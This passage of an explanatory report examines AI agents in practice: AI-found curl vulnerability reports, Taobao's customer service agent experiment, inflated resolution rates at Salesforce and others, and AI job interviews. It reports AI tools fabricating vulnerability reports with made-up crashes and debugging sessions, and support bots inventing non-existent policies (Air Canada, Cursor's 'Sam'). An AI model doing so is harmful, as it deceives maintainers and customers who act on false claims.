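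The table also has no column for bugs that pose no security risk, which was the most common verdict at curl. Anthropic had rated one of curl's 45 reports medium and 44 low. The maintainers lowered the medium one to low, agreed with four of the low ratings, and rejected the rest. The agent's rating matched theirs in 4 of 45 cases, or 9%.

Part of this gap comes from the people who rate the reports. The curl project has been getting stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, and in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) Stenberg writes that he personally aims to decline more reports of flaws that would not hurt any real user. Overloaded maintainers have a reason to rate reports lower, because each confirmed vulnerability means more work. But curl now assesses these reports in public, and anyone can object to a rating and get it reconsidered (*Scrutinize our assessments*,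 2026).

Stenberg's reasons for declining reports are also fairly convincing. Agents often combine curl's many options in sequences that nobody is likely to use. Some of the failures they find happen every time, so a programmer who wrote such a sequence would notice at once. The agent correctly identifies a fault in curl but lacks information about how people use it. Firefox may be an easier case because browsers routinely open pages written by strangers, so a mistake in handling a page is more likely to matter.

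People also find it hard to tell bugs from vulnerabilities. In his weekly letter of 18 April 2026, Stenberg recounts confirming a vulnerability one Friday that month, then withdrawing the decision and calling it just a bug. In *ignore the slop* (2026), he writes that human reporters were also bad at making this distinction. He has no current human reports to compare with, because all of the hundreds of vulnerability reports that curl received in the preceding few months involved AI.

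### The flood of invented reports

A year earlier, the curl maintainers were instead receiving many AI-written reports of flaws that did not exist. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), a talk to other developers, Stenberg examined one of these reports. The function it described as faulty was not in curl, the crash did not happen, and the debugging session offered as proof was made up.

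Such a report takes minutes to generate and much longer to disprove. In September 2025, curl's security team had seven members and received three or four reports a week. Assessing each report took a few hours to several days and usually involved more than one member, according to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025).

curl's bug bounty probably made the problem worse. Since 2019 it had paid from $500 for a low-severity flaw to $10,000 for a critical one, and Stenberg thought this was why reporters called every flaw critical. LWN, a news site about free software, describes what he tried. He made reporters declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned people, but they could open new accounts the next day. Shaming them in public helped a little. The project ended the bounty on 1 February 2026.

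Within a few months the invented reports had almost disappeared. In Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* (2026), Stenberg mainly credits better tools, since other projects saw the same change and the platform that handled curl's reports had done almost nothing new. The end of the bounty at about the same time may also have helped. Even during the flood, people had written good reports with AI, and Stenberg knew of more than a hundred that led to fixes, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*.

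Invented reports had disappeared, but more than half of the reports still described neither a vulnerability nor an ordinary bug. The same Swedish trade paper reported in *Nödrop* that in April 2026 the maintainers were confirming 15–16% of reports as vulnerabilities, and another 30% were ordinary bugs. According to Stenberg's letter of 11 April, some of the others pointed to unclear documentation, which the maintainers could at least improve.

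### What made a report useful

The later reports differ most clearly from the invented ones in giving maintainers evidence they can test. Agents now often supply a working reproducer, which Stenberg says was once a complicated part of a reporter's job. This fits the agents' record of being right about whether a flaw is real but unreliable about its severity, since a reproducer helps only to show that the flaw is real.

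Maintainers, by contrast, can infer very little from good presentation, because AI-written reports are polished whether or not they are right. The reports also run to hundreds of lines and repeat themselves. curl's disclosure policy asks reporters to explain the problem briefly in their own words, and Stenberg prefers a short opening paragraph by a person, followed by the full report. A few of the patches that came with the 45 reports were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through the report and write the fix.

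Skilled people between the agent and the maintainer also seem to help. Engineers at the security company Aisle ran its AI tools on curl for about a year, which led to 35 published vulnerabilities, more than any other group or person has found there. In *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026), Stenberg attributes this to accurate findings backed by a team of skilled humans. But he doesn't say how many of Aisle's reports curl rejected, and Aisle searched the code when there were more flaws left to find.

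Expert involvement doesn't guarantee good reports. In June an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, spent a week on curl and listed 22 issues. A week later the maintainers were treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability, according to Stenberg's letter of 12 June. His *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview also found a single vulnerability in curl. In a passage quoted by bubbles.town, he concluded that the excitement about the model was mainly marketing. That may be unfair to the model, because developers have searched few programs as thoroughly as curl, and Firefox had far more for it to find.

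### Whether people are the bottleneck

Anthropic says human review is the step that limits how many flaws it can report. Its dashboard supports this, especially when compared with the May counts in Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* (2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
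| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Fixed | 97 | 629 |

The firms checked about 27 flaws a day over this period. At that rate they would need more than three years to check the remaining candidates, even if the models found nothing new. Anthropic has sent 3,225 of its reports to maintainers without an outside check, sometimes at a project's request. This shortens Anthropic's queue but leaves the maintainers to check the reports.

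Maintainers have fixed only 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported, and the number of reported but unfixed flaws has tripled since May. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down by then, according to Techzine. The low share of fixes doesn't by itself prove a shortage of people, because some reports are recent and maintainers may reasonably decide that a trivial bug can wait. At curl, maintainers dealt with about 30 of the 41 real problems within two weeks, most of them ordinary bugs.

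The cost of finding flaws has dropped much faster than the cost of judging them. In his talk, Stenberg quotes an example from Contrast Security, which sells security software. An AI scan of a company's application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, which would cost $128,000 to review at half an hour each. The half hour is an assumption, but Stenberg estimates that reviewing a report for curl takes hours to days. He finds that better reports take longer to assess, while the fix is usually quick once the team confirms the problem.

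Stenberg's workload has grown as a result. In 2025 curl received a report every 50 hours on average. By May 2026 it was getting more than one a day, Stenberg wrote in a post quoted by Willison, adding that his wife had become concerned about his hours. From 1 July to 3 August, the project accepted vulnerability reports only from customers with paid support so that its maintainers could rest, according to OpenNET, a Russian-language news site. In October about ten a day arrived for several days, according to his letter of 24 October. Some of the work is duplicated because people who run the same tools find the same flaws.

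The maintainers considered dismissing every low-severity report. They decided against it because someone else would register the real vulnerabilities anyway through the public catalogue's appeals process. Since 26 October they have instead asked people to submit low- and medium-severity reports in public, where outsiders can help assess them. Stenberg expects this to spread the work among more people, but not to reduce the work each report takes.

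## What happens when a customer service agent hands over to a person?

A customer service worker who takes over from an agent has to assess its work in the middle of a conversation, with the customer waiting and perhaps already annoyed, whereas the maintainers of curl can take days over an agent's report.

The best evidence on such handovers comes from an experiment that Wang and colleagues ran at Alibaba. Workers did well when they took over after the agent had met a request it couldn't handle, but much worse when the customer had already become frustrated. Customers also gave low ratings to chats the agent finished alone, although they didn't come back with the same problem any more often.

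### How Taobao divided the work

About 38,000 people worked in customer service for Taobao, Alibaba's main online marketplace, in 2024. They worked remotely and independently, and those in the experiment handled about three chats at a time. A simple rule-based chatbot dealt with each inquiry first. If it failed, a worker took over and followed standard procedures, decision trees of approved replies and actions for common problems.

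Alibaba developed its agent in May 2024 to take workers' chats about standard problems. These made up 39,432 (5.8%) of the 680,676 chats that the 647 workers received in August 2024, and people handled the rest from start to finish. More than half of the agent's chats were about payments, compared with 7% of all chats. Taobao labelled chats in the same way for workers who didn't have the agent, so Wang and colleagues could compare the same kind of chat in both groups.

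The agent works out the problem from the customer's order and chat history, asks clarifying questions, and applies the standard procedure. Two algorithms monitor the conversation, one checking for language that suggests frustration and the other for signs that the customer wants something the agent can't handle. Either can pass the chat to the worker responsible for it. The worker can also watch on a separate screen and step in at any time. After taking over, the worker finishes the chat.

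Workers' pay may have affected how hard they tried. For ordinary chats, Alibaba paid workers per chat, multiplied by a quality bonus. For the kind of chat the agent handled, it paid per chat, whoever did the work, and Wang and colleagues mention no quality bonus. If there was none, a worker earned the same whether a chat taken over from the agent ended well or badly.

### Faster chats, lower ratings

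Nobody in the experiment had the agent for the first two weeks of August, and one group had it for the remaining 17 days. Wang and colleagues compared how each group's results changed between the two periods.

In the chats that the agent could take, average duration fell by about 15.5% (a fall of 0.168 in the logarithm of duration). Customer ratings fell by 0.412 points on a five-point scale, a large drop given the average of 3.57 across all chats. Repeat contact about the same issue within seven days rose by 2.3 percentage points, but the rise was not statistically significant.

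Wang and colleagues conclude that the agent had little effect on repeat contact, but the data are compatible with anything from a tiny fall to a rise of about five percentage points. When they repeated the analysis by the hour instead of by the day, they found a statistically significant rise of 2.5 points, or one more returning customer for every 40 chats. That is small compared with the 43% of all chats that lead to a repeat contact, but it isn't clearly zero.

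The agent also seems to have helped with the chats it didn't touch. Workers who had the agent finished their other chats 1.8% faster and got ratings 0.091 points higher, with no change in repeat contact. Wang and colleagues suggest that these workers could pay more attention to the chats that needed a person. Consistent with this, they switched away from those chats less often and spent six fewer seconds per chat looking at something else, although they had as many chats open as before. Six seconds is only about 3% of the average time away, though, and the experiment can't show that the extra attention caused the better ratings.

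Across all chats, duration fell by 3.2% and ratings did not change significantly. The overall result looks harmless largely because the agent took so few chats. If both effects stayed the same size, the lower ratings on the agent's chats would outweigh the gains elsewhere once it took more than about 18% of chats. The gains might grow as the agent relieved workers of more chats, so the threshold could be higher. Still, a company whose agent answers half its customers can't assume it would get Taobao's overall result.

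### Four ways a chat could go

Wang and colleagues sorted 11,069 of the agent's chats by whether and why a person took over. They paired each with a chat that a worker without the agent had handled alone, choosing pairs that were similar in topic, in the mood and urgency of the customer's first message, and in the worker's past performance. The table compares the agent's chats with their pairs.

| What happened | Share of the agent's chats | Duration | Repeat contact | Rating |
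|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation: an algorithm passed on a request the agent couldn't handle | 44.1% | +21% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Emotional escalation: an algorithm passed on a customer who seemed frustrated | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| The worker took over on their own initiative | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| No escalation: the agent finished alone | 35.0% | −48% | No significant change | −0.86 |

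(Wang and colleagues quote the logarithms as percentages here too, so their figures for duration are 19.1%, 40.8%, 9.5% and −64.6%.)

The agent finished just over a third of its chats alone, or about 2% of everything customers brought to these workers. All the time saved came from those chats. The rest took longer than if a worker had handled them from the start, because the customer went through the problem with the agent first.

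Emotional escalations had the worst results, but they were rare. Weighted by their share of chats, they account for less than a fifth of the total fall in ratings, while chats that no person took over account for about two-thirds. Better handling after a takeover would therefore have recovered only a small part of the fall.

These comparisons are weaker evidence than the overall results because escalation wasn't random, although Alibaba did assign the agent at random. The emotional group contains only customers who became frustrated. The customers they were matched with started in a similar mood, but most of them probably stayed calm. Some of the frustrated customers would have been just as unhappy with a person, for example if they couldn't have a refund, so the table probably exaggerates the harm the agent did in this group.

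For the chats without escalation, the bias is in the opposite direction. That group contains only chats in which neither the algorithms nor the worker saw a problem, so they should have been easier than the chats they were paired with and received better ratings. They received worse ones, so the real penalty may be larger than 0.86 points. For the same reason, the agent's speed advantage is probably smaller than 48%.

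The ratings are also uncertain because customers rated only 17% of chats. The share was about the same for workers with and without the agent, which is reassuring for the overall result. But customers rated 23% of chats in the emotional comparison and only 15–17% in the others. Frustrated customers may be more likely to leave a rating, which would make the drop look bigger than it was. The drop is also based on only 446 rated chats across both sides of the comparison.

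### Why frustrated customers were hard to win back

Wang and colleagues include a chat that shows how frustration can start. The customer had paid 653 for a product and received a refund of 598. The agent apologised and, after the customer sent a screenshot of the refund, correctly replied that it had gone through but added that there was no issue, when the customer was asking about the missing 55. A worker then took over, found a service fee that the customer hadn't included in the refund request, and refunded it, which delighted the customer.

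Workers stepped in fairly early in technical escalations, after about three rounds between the customer and the agent. Emotional escalations usually came late in the chat, when the customer's mood had already deteriorated, and workers stepped in after roughly seven rounds. These are estimates based on the average number of exchanges and the workers' share of them.

Workers also put less into the late rescues. They sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with 10.0 in technical escalations. A language model that Wang and colleagues used to grade the messages classed 44% of the workers as proactive, compared with 57%, and found that they asked fewer useful questions and offered less specific solutions. They showed just as much empathy. (People who graded a sample of 500 chats agreed with the model more than 90% of the time.)

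Wang and colleagues attribute this to learned helplessness, in which people stop trying because they learn from experience that effort makes no difference. That's plausible, but they didn't ask the workers. After seven rounds, the agent may already have asked the obvious questions, leaving the worker fewer to ask. A fed-up customer may also cut the chat short. Wang and colleagues treat the workers' 43% share of the rounds in these chats as a sign of low effort, but that share would be low after a late takeover however hard the worker tried.

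The takeovers that workers started themselves give some support for stepping in early. They happened about as early as the technical escalations, and ratings fell by 0.52 points instead of 0.93. But timing can't fully explain the difference, because ratings in technical escalations didn't fall at all. Workers chose which chats to take over, and they may have picked those where they saw annoyance starting, or those they thought they could save.

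An experiment could separate these explanations by randomly varying how sensitive the frustration algorithm is. Some customers would reach a person at the first sign of annoyance and others only after several. A more sensitive algorithm would catch more customers who were about to lose patience, but it would also hand over more who were content, which would use up some of the time the agent saves.

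Newer models might detect frustration sooner. The model that graded the Taobao chats is much more recent than the agent, and it agreed with people on the customer's mood in 87% of the chats in the sample. But it sometimes missed mild annoyance, the kind of early sign Alibaba would need to catch. When a customer wrote "Hello, why can I not use the red envelopes?" (a kind of promotion), the model rated the message neutral, while people who knew the business heard some frustration, because a promotion that doesn't work tends to annoy customers.

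*Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes an agent that questions customers and routes them to the right help. Its developers report precision and recall above 90% for its decisions to hand over. Software used to grade the agent's conversations agreed with human graders 76–92% of the time on objective criteria, but only about 60% of the time on qualities such as empathy and frustration. A company that relied on such software to check its agent would have a poor idea of how its customers feel.

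### Why customers marked down the agent's own chats

Wang and colleagues attribute the low ratings for unescalated chats to how the agent communicated, since those customers came back no more often than customers served by workers. They didn't test this directly, but the technical escalations offer some indirect support. Those customers also started with the agent, but they gave normal ratings after reaching a person. So a short exchange with the agent did no lasting damage to ratings, and customers may have minded never reaching a person.

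Sympathy from a machine may make things worse. Han, Yin and Zhang found that when a chatbot recognised and responded to customers' emotions, customers thought it less competent and were less satisfied with the service, while the same empathy from a person helped. Taobao's agent told the customer with the missing 55 that it was "deeply sorry", then failed to address the question.

In an earlier experiment at Taobao, *Generative AI in Action* (2026), the AI only suggested replies, and new workers chatted with the customers. Ratings rose, and repeat contact didn't change significantly. These results are consistent with customers objecting to the agent's manner or to not dealing with a person, though the two experiments differ in many other ways, including the workers and the kinds of chat.

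Equal rates of repeat contact also don't prove that the agent solved as many problems, because customers who give up or believe a wrong answer don't come back either. Some of the low ratings might come from these customers. Companies that report how many requests their agents resolve face the same difficulty.

### When a worker seems like a bot

A chatbot's failure can also affect how the customer sees the person who takes over. Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas of Harvard Business School studied 138 workers and over 250,000 conversations at a food subscription company. An AI tool suggested replies, and the workers decided what to send. The company gave workers the tool in random order, so those still waiting for it served as a comparison group.

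Workers with the tool replied 22% faster, and their customers ended the conversation in a better mood, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*. But when customers were passed to a worker because a chatbot had failed to understand them, very quick replies made them suspect they were still talking to a bot. Slower replies improved these customers' mood.

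The result on slower replies is weaker evidence than the main findings, because the company randomised access to the tool and not the speed of replies after a failed chatbot. The data are also old. *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* dates them from December 2020 to November 2021, ending a year before ChatGPT's release. Customers who now expect bots to be fluent may look for different signs that they are talking to one.

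Workers used a slightly smaller share of the tool's suggestions (1.8 percentage points less) after a chatbot had failed. They may have trusted the AI less after seeing a bot fail, or they may have guessed that the customer was tired of dealing with machines. The appendices don't rule out either explanation. They also suggest telling the customer that a person is now answering, which would be simpler than slowing down.

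Taobao might have benefited from this. In the refund chat, the worker's first message begins "Dear, please wait for a moment", using the agent's form of address, with no indication that a person has taken over. One reason for an emotional escalation was that the customer had begun to doubt who or what was answering, and a customer with that doubt could easily have taken the worker for the same machine.

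Workers in a chat cannot fix the cause of some customers' frustration. At the company the Harvard researchers studied, the tool barely improved the mood of customers who had complained before. One customer kept receiving the wrong deliveries because of problems at a new distribution centre. With the AI's help, the worker could explain this and offer credit, but the customer replied that it was "not a solution".

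### Who should watch the agent

Taobao's workers supervised the agent while handling chats of their own. Wang and colleagues discuss having some workers only supervise. These workers might notice a customer's frustration earlier, but they would spend their days with customers the agent had failed to help, and they could lose touch with ordinary service work. The gains on workers' own chats would also disappear if they depend on the same person doing both jobs. The experiment tested only the combined role, so it can't show which arrangement is better.

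Other studies suggest the worry about strain is reasonable. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a telemarketing experiment with 40 sales workers and 3,144 customers. A chatbot screened out uninterested customers and left the workers with the harder conversations. Less skilled workers took longer over these conversations and reported stress and lower morale, whereas more skilled workers felt freer and more motivated. The skill of the person supervising an agent may therefore matter as much as whether they do it full time.

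Mixed roles have drawbacks too. *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents*, by Zhang and Narayandas, found that an AI tool improved the mood of workers who only handled chats, especially newer ones, but worsened the mood of those who also worked in other channels. The paper's explanation is that work without the tool felt worse by comparison. The tool helped workers write, so the study is only a rough guide to how people feel about supervising an agent that writes on its own.

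### What has changed since 2024

Alibaba's agent is now more than two years old, and current models can handle more kinds of request, which should reduce technical escalations. Frustrated customers, the group that workers found hardest to help, would then make up a larger share of handovers. It is much less certain that customers would rate the newer agents better, since ratings in 2024 were low even in chats where the agent seemed to have done its job.

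Newer experiments address related questions. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) compares an AI sales agent with 59 live-chat staff on 20 websites that sell furniture, hotel stays, holiday rentals and beauty products. The agent says that it is an AI, and the staff keep their usual hours and scripts. The comparison is realistic, but it mainly tests whether the agent sells nearly as much as the staff. A shopper asking about a sofa is also in a different situation from a customer who has already explained the same problem several times.

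In *Boundaries of Generative AI Capabilities in Multi-tasking Environments*, Wu and Zhu (2026) registered three experiments that compare AI with human service workers on inquiries with different mixtures of demands. Hired students play the customers from scenario cards, so the researchers can control exactly what each customer wants, which Alibaba could not do. But the students have no money at stake, and any frustration would be partly an act.

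According to *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026), Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce pass the conversation history to the worker at the handover, and Intercom's Fin can add an AI-written summary. This saves customers from repeating themselves, but the worker may still misunderstand the problem, and a summary can include the agent's own misunderstanding. If Taobao's agent had summarised the refund chat, it might well have written that the refund had gone through and there was no issue.

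## How many customer requests do service agents really settle?

If the Taobao customer with the missing 55 had given up after the agent's reply, Alibaba would have recorded the chat as one the agent finished alone. Many of the success rates companies publish for their service agents could include chats like this. The published rates for 2025 and 2026 are mostly between 60% and 85%, but the share of customers whose problem the agent solved is probably lower.

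### Contained or resolved

A company can calculate its containment rate, the share of conversations that never reach a person, from its logs, but to measure its resolution rate it has to find out what happened to the customers afterwards.

Suppose that 1,000 customers start a conversation with a shop's agent. All the numbers here are invented.

| What happened | Conversations |
|---|---|
| The customer reached a person | 200 |
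| The customer gave up partway through | 130 |
| The customer got an answer but came back with the same problem within a week | 90 |
| The customer believed a wrong answer and never came back | 40 |
| The agent solved the problem | 540 |

The containment rate is 80%, but the resolution rate is 54%. If the shop subtracts the customers who gave up, the containment rate falls to 67%, and subtracting those who came back lowers it to 58%. The shop can't identify the last 40 unresolved requests from its logs, so someone would have to check the answers or ask the customers later.

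Containment can also rise while the service gets worse. If the shop hid the option to ask for a person, half of the 200 customers who would have reached one might give up instead. Containment would rise to 90% without the agent solving any more problems.

Repeat contact is an imperfect measure too, because customers also come back after talking to human staff, as they often did at Taobao. A company needs its human staff's repeat-contact rate to tell whether the agent's is bad.

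These definitions now affect what companies pay. The business software company Salesforce charges for its Help Agent by the resolution, according to CX Today's *Why Salesforce Agentforce Contact Center Just Changed the Automation Scorecard*. The advisory firm Info-Tech Research Group warns that buyers could pay for conversations that look resolved on a dashboard but cause trouble later. In the invented shop, a vendor that counted every answered customer as a resolution would charge for 670 resolutions when its agent had solved 540 problems.

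### Why Salesforce's rate fell from 84% to 63%

Salesforce also uses its own product, Agentforce, to answer questions on its help site, and has reported the results several times since the launch in October 2024.

| Reported | Conversations so far | Resolution rate |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 380,000 | 84% |
| April 2025 | more than 500,000 | more than 84% |
| July 2025 | 1 million | 84% |
| April 2026 | 2.6 million | 63% |

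In its February announcement, Salesforce (2025) added that only 2% of requests needed a person, which would make the containment rate 98%. The agent neither resolved nor passed on the remaining 14% of conversations, or about 53,000. Many of those customers presumably gave up or found the answer elsewhere.

Tableau, a Salesforce company, describes an AI model that helps Salesforce separate true resolutions from "deflection", the industry's word for keeping customers away from staff. This is better than counting every conversation that never reaches staff as a success, but the model may misjudge some of them. Tableau's case study gives the resolution rate as both "more than 85%" and "nearly 80%" without explaining the difference.

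Salesforce (2026) reports 63% without mentioning the earlier 84%. If 63% is the average for all 2.6 million conversations, and the agent resolved 84% of the first million, it resolved only about half of the rest. Such a drop seems unlikely while language models were improving. The agent may have received harder questions, or Salesforce may have started counting more strictly, since it says it adopts better measures when it discovers them. If the counting changed, the 84% was probably too high.

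Salesforce also reports that customers were about as satisfied with the agent as with its human staff, but the two groups of customers may have had different problems. Staff get the customers whom the agent couldn't help, which probably lowers the staff's scores. In Alibaba's randomised comparison, the agent's ratings were clearly lower than those of human staff.

The agent also seems to have spared staff much less work than one would expect from an 84% resolution rate. VentureBeat reports that support cases had fallen by only 5% when the agent passed one million conversations. ITPro's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says the company has cut 4,000 customer support* reports that Benioff later put the agent's total at 1.5 million conversations and said people had handled about as many over the same time. If each conversation with a person was one support case, a 5% fall means about 80,000 fewer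 cases. At 84%, the agent would have resolved about 1.26 million conversations, so only about one in sixteen of those would have spared staff a case. Allowing for the 2% rise in site traffic that Tableau reports, the share would be about one in eleven.

This estimate is rough because the figures come from slightly different dates. The other customers would probably have searched the help pages or dropped the question. A quick answer may still have helped them, but it didn't replace a conversation with staff.

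Other companies' figures are harder to interpret because they come with even less detail. In Salesforce's *From Ideation to Action with Agentforce* (2026), the appliance maker Fisher & Paykel says that its self-service resolution rate rose from 30% to 60% within weeks. This is a customer's claim in a seller's white paper, and it doesn't define resolution.

### Job cuts and reversals

Benioff said on a podcast that Salesforce had reduced its support staff from about 9,000 to about 5,000, according to HR Dive. A 5% fall in cases can't explain a 44% fall in staff. Salesforce attributes the reduction to people leaving or moving to other jobs in the company, and says that hundreds moved. The company may have found other savings, or the remaining staff may have more work.

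Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, made the best-known claim. In early 2024 it announced that its assistant, which runs on OpenAI's models, was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents (Fortune, 2024). Klarna also claimed that AI handled two-thirds of its customer service conversations within the first month, according to Gizmodo. Both figures measure how much work the assistant handled, not how many problems it solved. The 700 was an estimate of equivalent work, though Salesforce and others have since described it as the number of employees Klarna replaced. Klarna was also using a few thousand agents from outside companies.

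In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that the company had focused too much on cost and that this had led to "lower quality", according to Fortune (2025). He doesn't seem to have published any measure of the decline. Klarna promised that customers could always reach a person and started testing a system in which staff log in remotely when they want to work. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that Siemiatkowski hoped these workers would eventually replace the outsourced agents.

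Siemiatkowski reversed the decision to economise on the human part of Klarna's service, but the company kept the assistant. A spokesperson told Fortune that Klarna was "still AI-first" in substance and was not replacing employees who left, apart from hiring freelancers for this programme. Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* reports secondhand that by early 2026 the company was claiming that the assistant did the work of more than 850 full-time agents. Siemiatkowski still expected Klarna to shrink from about 3,000 employees to fewer than 2,000 by 2030, according to Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030*.

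Commonwealth Bank of Australia had to withdraw a decision to cut 45 customer service jobs. According to ITPro, the bank announced in late July 2025 that it no longer needed the roles because a new voice bot, which sorts incoming calls, had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. Staff disagreed, and their union, the Finance Sector Union, says in *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

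The bank reversed the decision in August and apologised. It said it had not adequately considered "all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant, according to Digital Nation's *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*. The union says managers admitted they hadn't allowed for calls continuing to rise over several months.

Microsoft, which built the bank's new customer service platform with it, says the contact centre handled 50,000 calls a day, so even if the bot did remove 2,000 calls a week, that was a reduction of less than 1%. Ordinary changes in demand could easily be larger. To separate the bot's effect from that of a busy winter, the bank could have randomly chosen some customers to bypass the bot and compared how many in each group still needed a person.

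The bank later made much larger cuts. In July 2026, Bloomberg reported that hundreds of people working on the bank's online chat had lost their jobs as AI took over more of the work. Many worked for Nutun, a South African outsourcing company, according to Capital Brief's *CBA replaced hundreds of offshore roles with AI*, and one person familiar with the operation estimated savings of tens of millions of dollars a year. These reports rely on unnamed sources, and they don't show whether customers got better or worse help.

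Microsoft reports that about 84.6% of CommBank's self-service messaging interactions in May 2026 were "resolved end-to-end in the messaging channel". That might include chats where the customer gave up and phoned the next day. Information Age's *AI drives fresh CommBank job cuts* describes the chatbot as resolving almost nine in ten conversations without an employee's help, but the published figure may be closer to a containment rate, which is the share of chats that are not passed to an employee, whether or not the problem was solved.

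### Which requests agents settle

Klarna, Salesforce and Commonwealth Bank each give an overall rate, which depends heavily on what their customers ask. A hypothetical agent that solves 90% of simple requests and 20% of disputes would solve 76% of all requests if 80% were simple and the rest were disputes. If only half were simple, it would solve 55%, with no change in its ability. Salesforce's lower rate could partly reflect a similar change in the mix of requests.

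How companies divide work between AI and staff is some evidence of what agents do well. At Commonwealth Bank, an AI system identifies what the customer wants and routes the request. Conversational AI answers simple questions, and for questions about the bank's public information it looks up the relevant pages first. Fraud disputes go through a fixed sequence of steps. If a customer's language suggests they are vulnerable, the bank expects a person to get involved. Klarna's staff likewise take complaints and complex problems, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Promises Customers ‘Human Connection’ Amid AI Adoption*.

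This division makes sense. An agent only has to find the right record to report where an order is. A refund within policy has a written condition and a known amount, so software can check the result. A password reset is also routine once the agent has confirmed who is asking, though fraudsters have a reason to attack that check.

Disputes and exceptions are harder because, as with Ana's coat, the records may be wrong or the written rule may not fit the case. After an earlier failure, the agent also has to work out what went wrong, and it may not be able to fix it in a chat.

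But the division reflects which requests companies are willing to give agents, and companies may be too cautious about some and too bold about others. Even categories that look simple contain difficult cases, as the many technical escalations at Taobao showed. Resolution rates for each type of request, for both agents and staff, would be much more informative than the overall figures.

### When an agent invents a policy

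An agent can also fail by telling a customer about a rule that doesn't exist. This is worse than failing to answer, because the customer may act on the false rule and the company may record the conversation as resolved.

The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and he asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. He bought full-price tickets, but Air Canada refused the claim because its policy didn't allow applications after travel. The chatbot's reply had included a link to the correct policy.

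The tribunal understood Air Canada to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. It rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether on a page or from a chatbot. It also saw no reason customers should have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including C$650.88 in damages.

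The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and a person, not a language model, may have written the chatbot's wrong answer. Moffatt used the chatbot in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, and Air Canada didn't explain to the tribunal how it worked. But the tribunal's reasoning didn't depend on the technology, so a company would have little reason to expect a better result with a newer agent.

In April 2025, an AI support bot at Cursor, which makes an AI tool for programmers, cited a company policy that did not exist. Some users found that the program logged them out when they switched computers. When one of them emailed support, the bot, which signed itself "Sam", replied that a subscription covered only one device as a security measure. Users shared the reply online, and some announced that they were cancelling. Michael Truell, a co-founder, apologised and explained that the reply had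 come from an AI bot. The company refunded the user and began labelling AI replies to support emails.

Cursor accepted responsibility without a court case, but lost some goodwill. It also found out quickly because many programmers had the same problem and discussed it with each other. An invented rule about one person's refund could easily go unnoticed, since the customer may have no reason to doubt it. To find such errors, a company could regularly check a sample of its agent's answers against its written policies, including those from conversations that ended without a complaint.

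## Can an agent interview job applicants as well as a recruiter?

An interviewer decides what to ask next, and whoever makes the hiring decision judges the applicant from the answers, though one person often does both. The best evidence on interviewing agents comes from a large randomised experiment in the Philippines, in which an agent interviewed applicants for entry-level jobs but did not decide whom to hire. It interviewed at least as well as human recruiters, and slightly more of its applicants were still in the job a month after starting. The reasons for this are less clear, and the experiment provides little evidence about skilled jobs.

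### How PSG divided the work

PSG Global Solutions, part of the outsourcing company Teleperformance, recruits customer service workers in the Philippines for large American and European companies. The jobs pay about $280 to $435 a month. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, followed the 70,884 applications that PSG received between March and June 2025. Of these, 67,056 were eligible, and a computer assigned each to one of three conditions:

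- The agent interviewed the applicant (40,103 applications).
- A recruiter interviewed the applicant (13,557).
- The applicant chose between the two (13,396).

The agent interviews applicants by phone. At the start of the call, it tells the applicant that it is an AI and that a person will make the hiring decision. One program turns the applicant's speech into text, a language model generates a response, and another program converts the response to speech.

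Recruiters and the agent follow the same guide, which has up to 14 topics, such as where applicants live, which shifts they can work and what jobs they have had. A full interview takes 10 to 20 minutes. The interviewer chooses the follow-up questions. For example, if an applicant mentions leaving her last job after two months, the interviewer has to decide whether to ask why, and whether her answer is good enough to move on.

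Applicants then take a half-hour test of English and reasoning. A recruiter reviews the recording, transcript and test results, scores the interview from 1 to 3, and decides whether to make an offer. The agent therefore took over the judgement of what to ask next, but not of whom to hire.

### More hires, who stayed as long

The first three rows of the table cover everyone assigned to the recruiters or the agent, including people who never completed an interview.

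| | Recruiter | Agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | +1.03 points (12%) |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | +0.99 points (18%) |
| Still employed a month after starting | 4.62% | 5.42% | +0.80 points (17%) |
| Of those who started, still employed after a month | 82% | 82% | none |

All three differences in the upper rows are statistically significant, but they are smaller than they look from the percentages in brackets. For every 1,000 applicants, the agent's interviews led to about ten more offers, ten more starts and eight more workers who stayed for a month.

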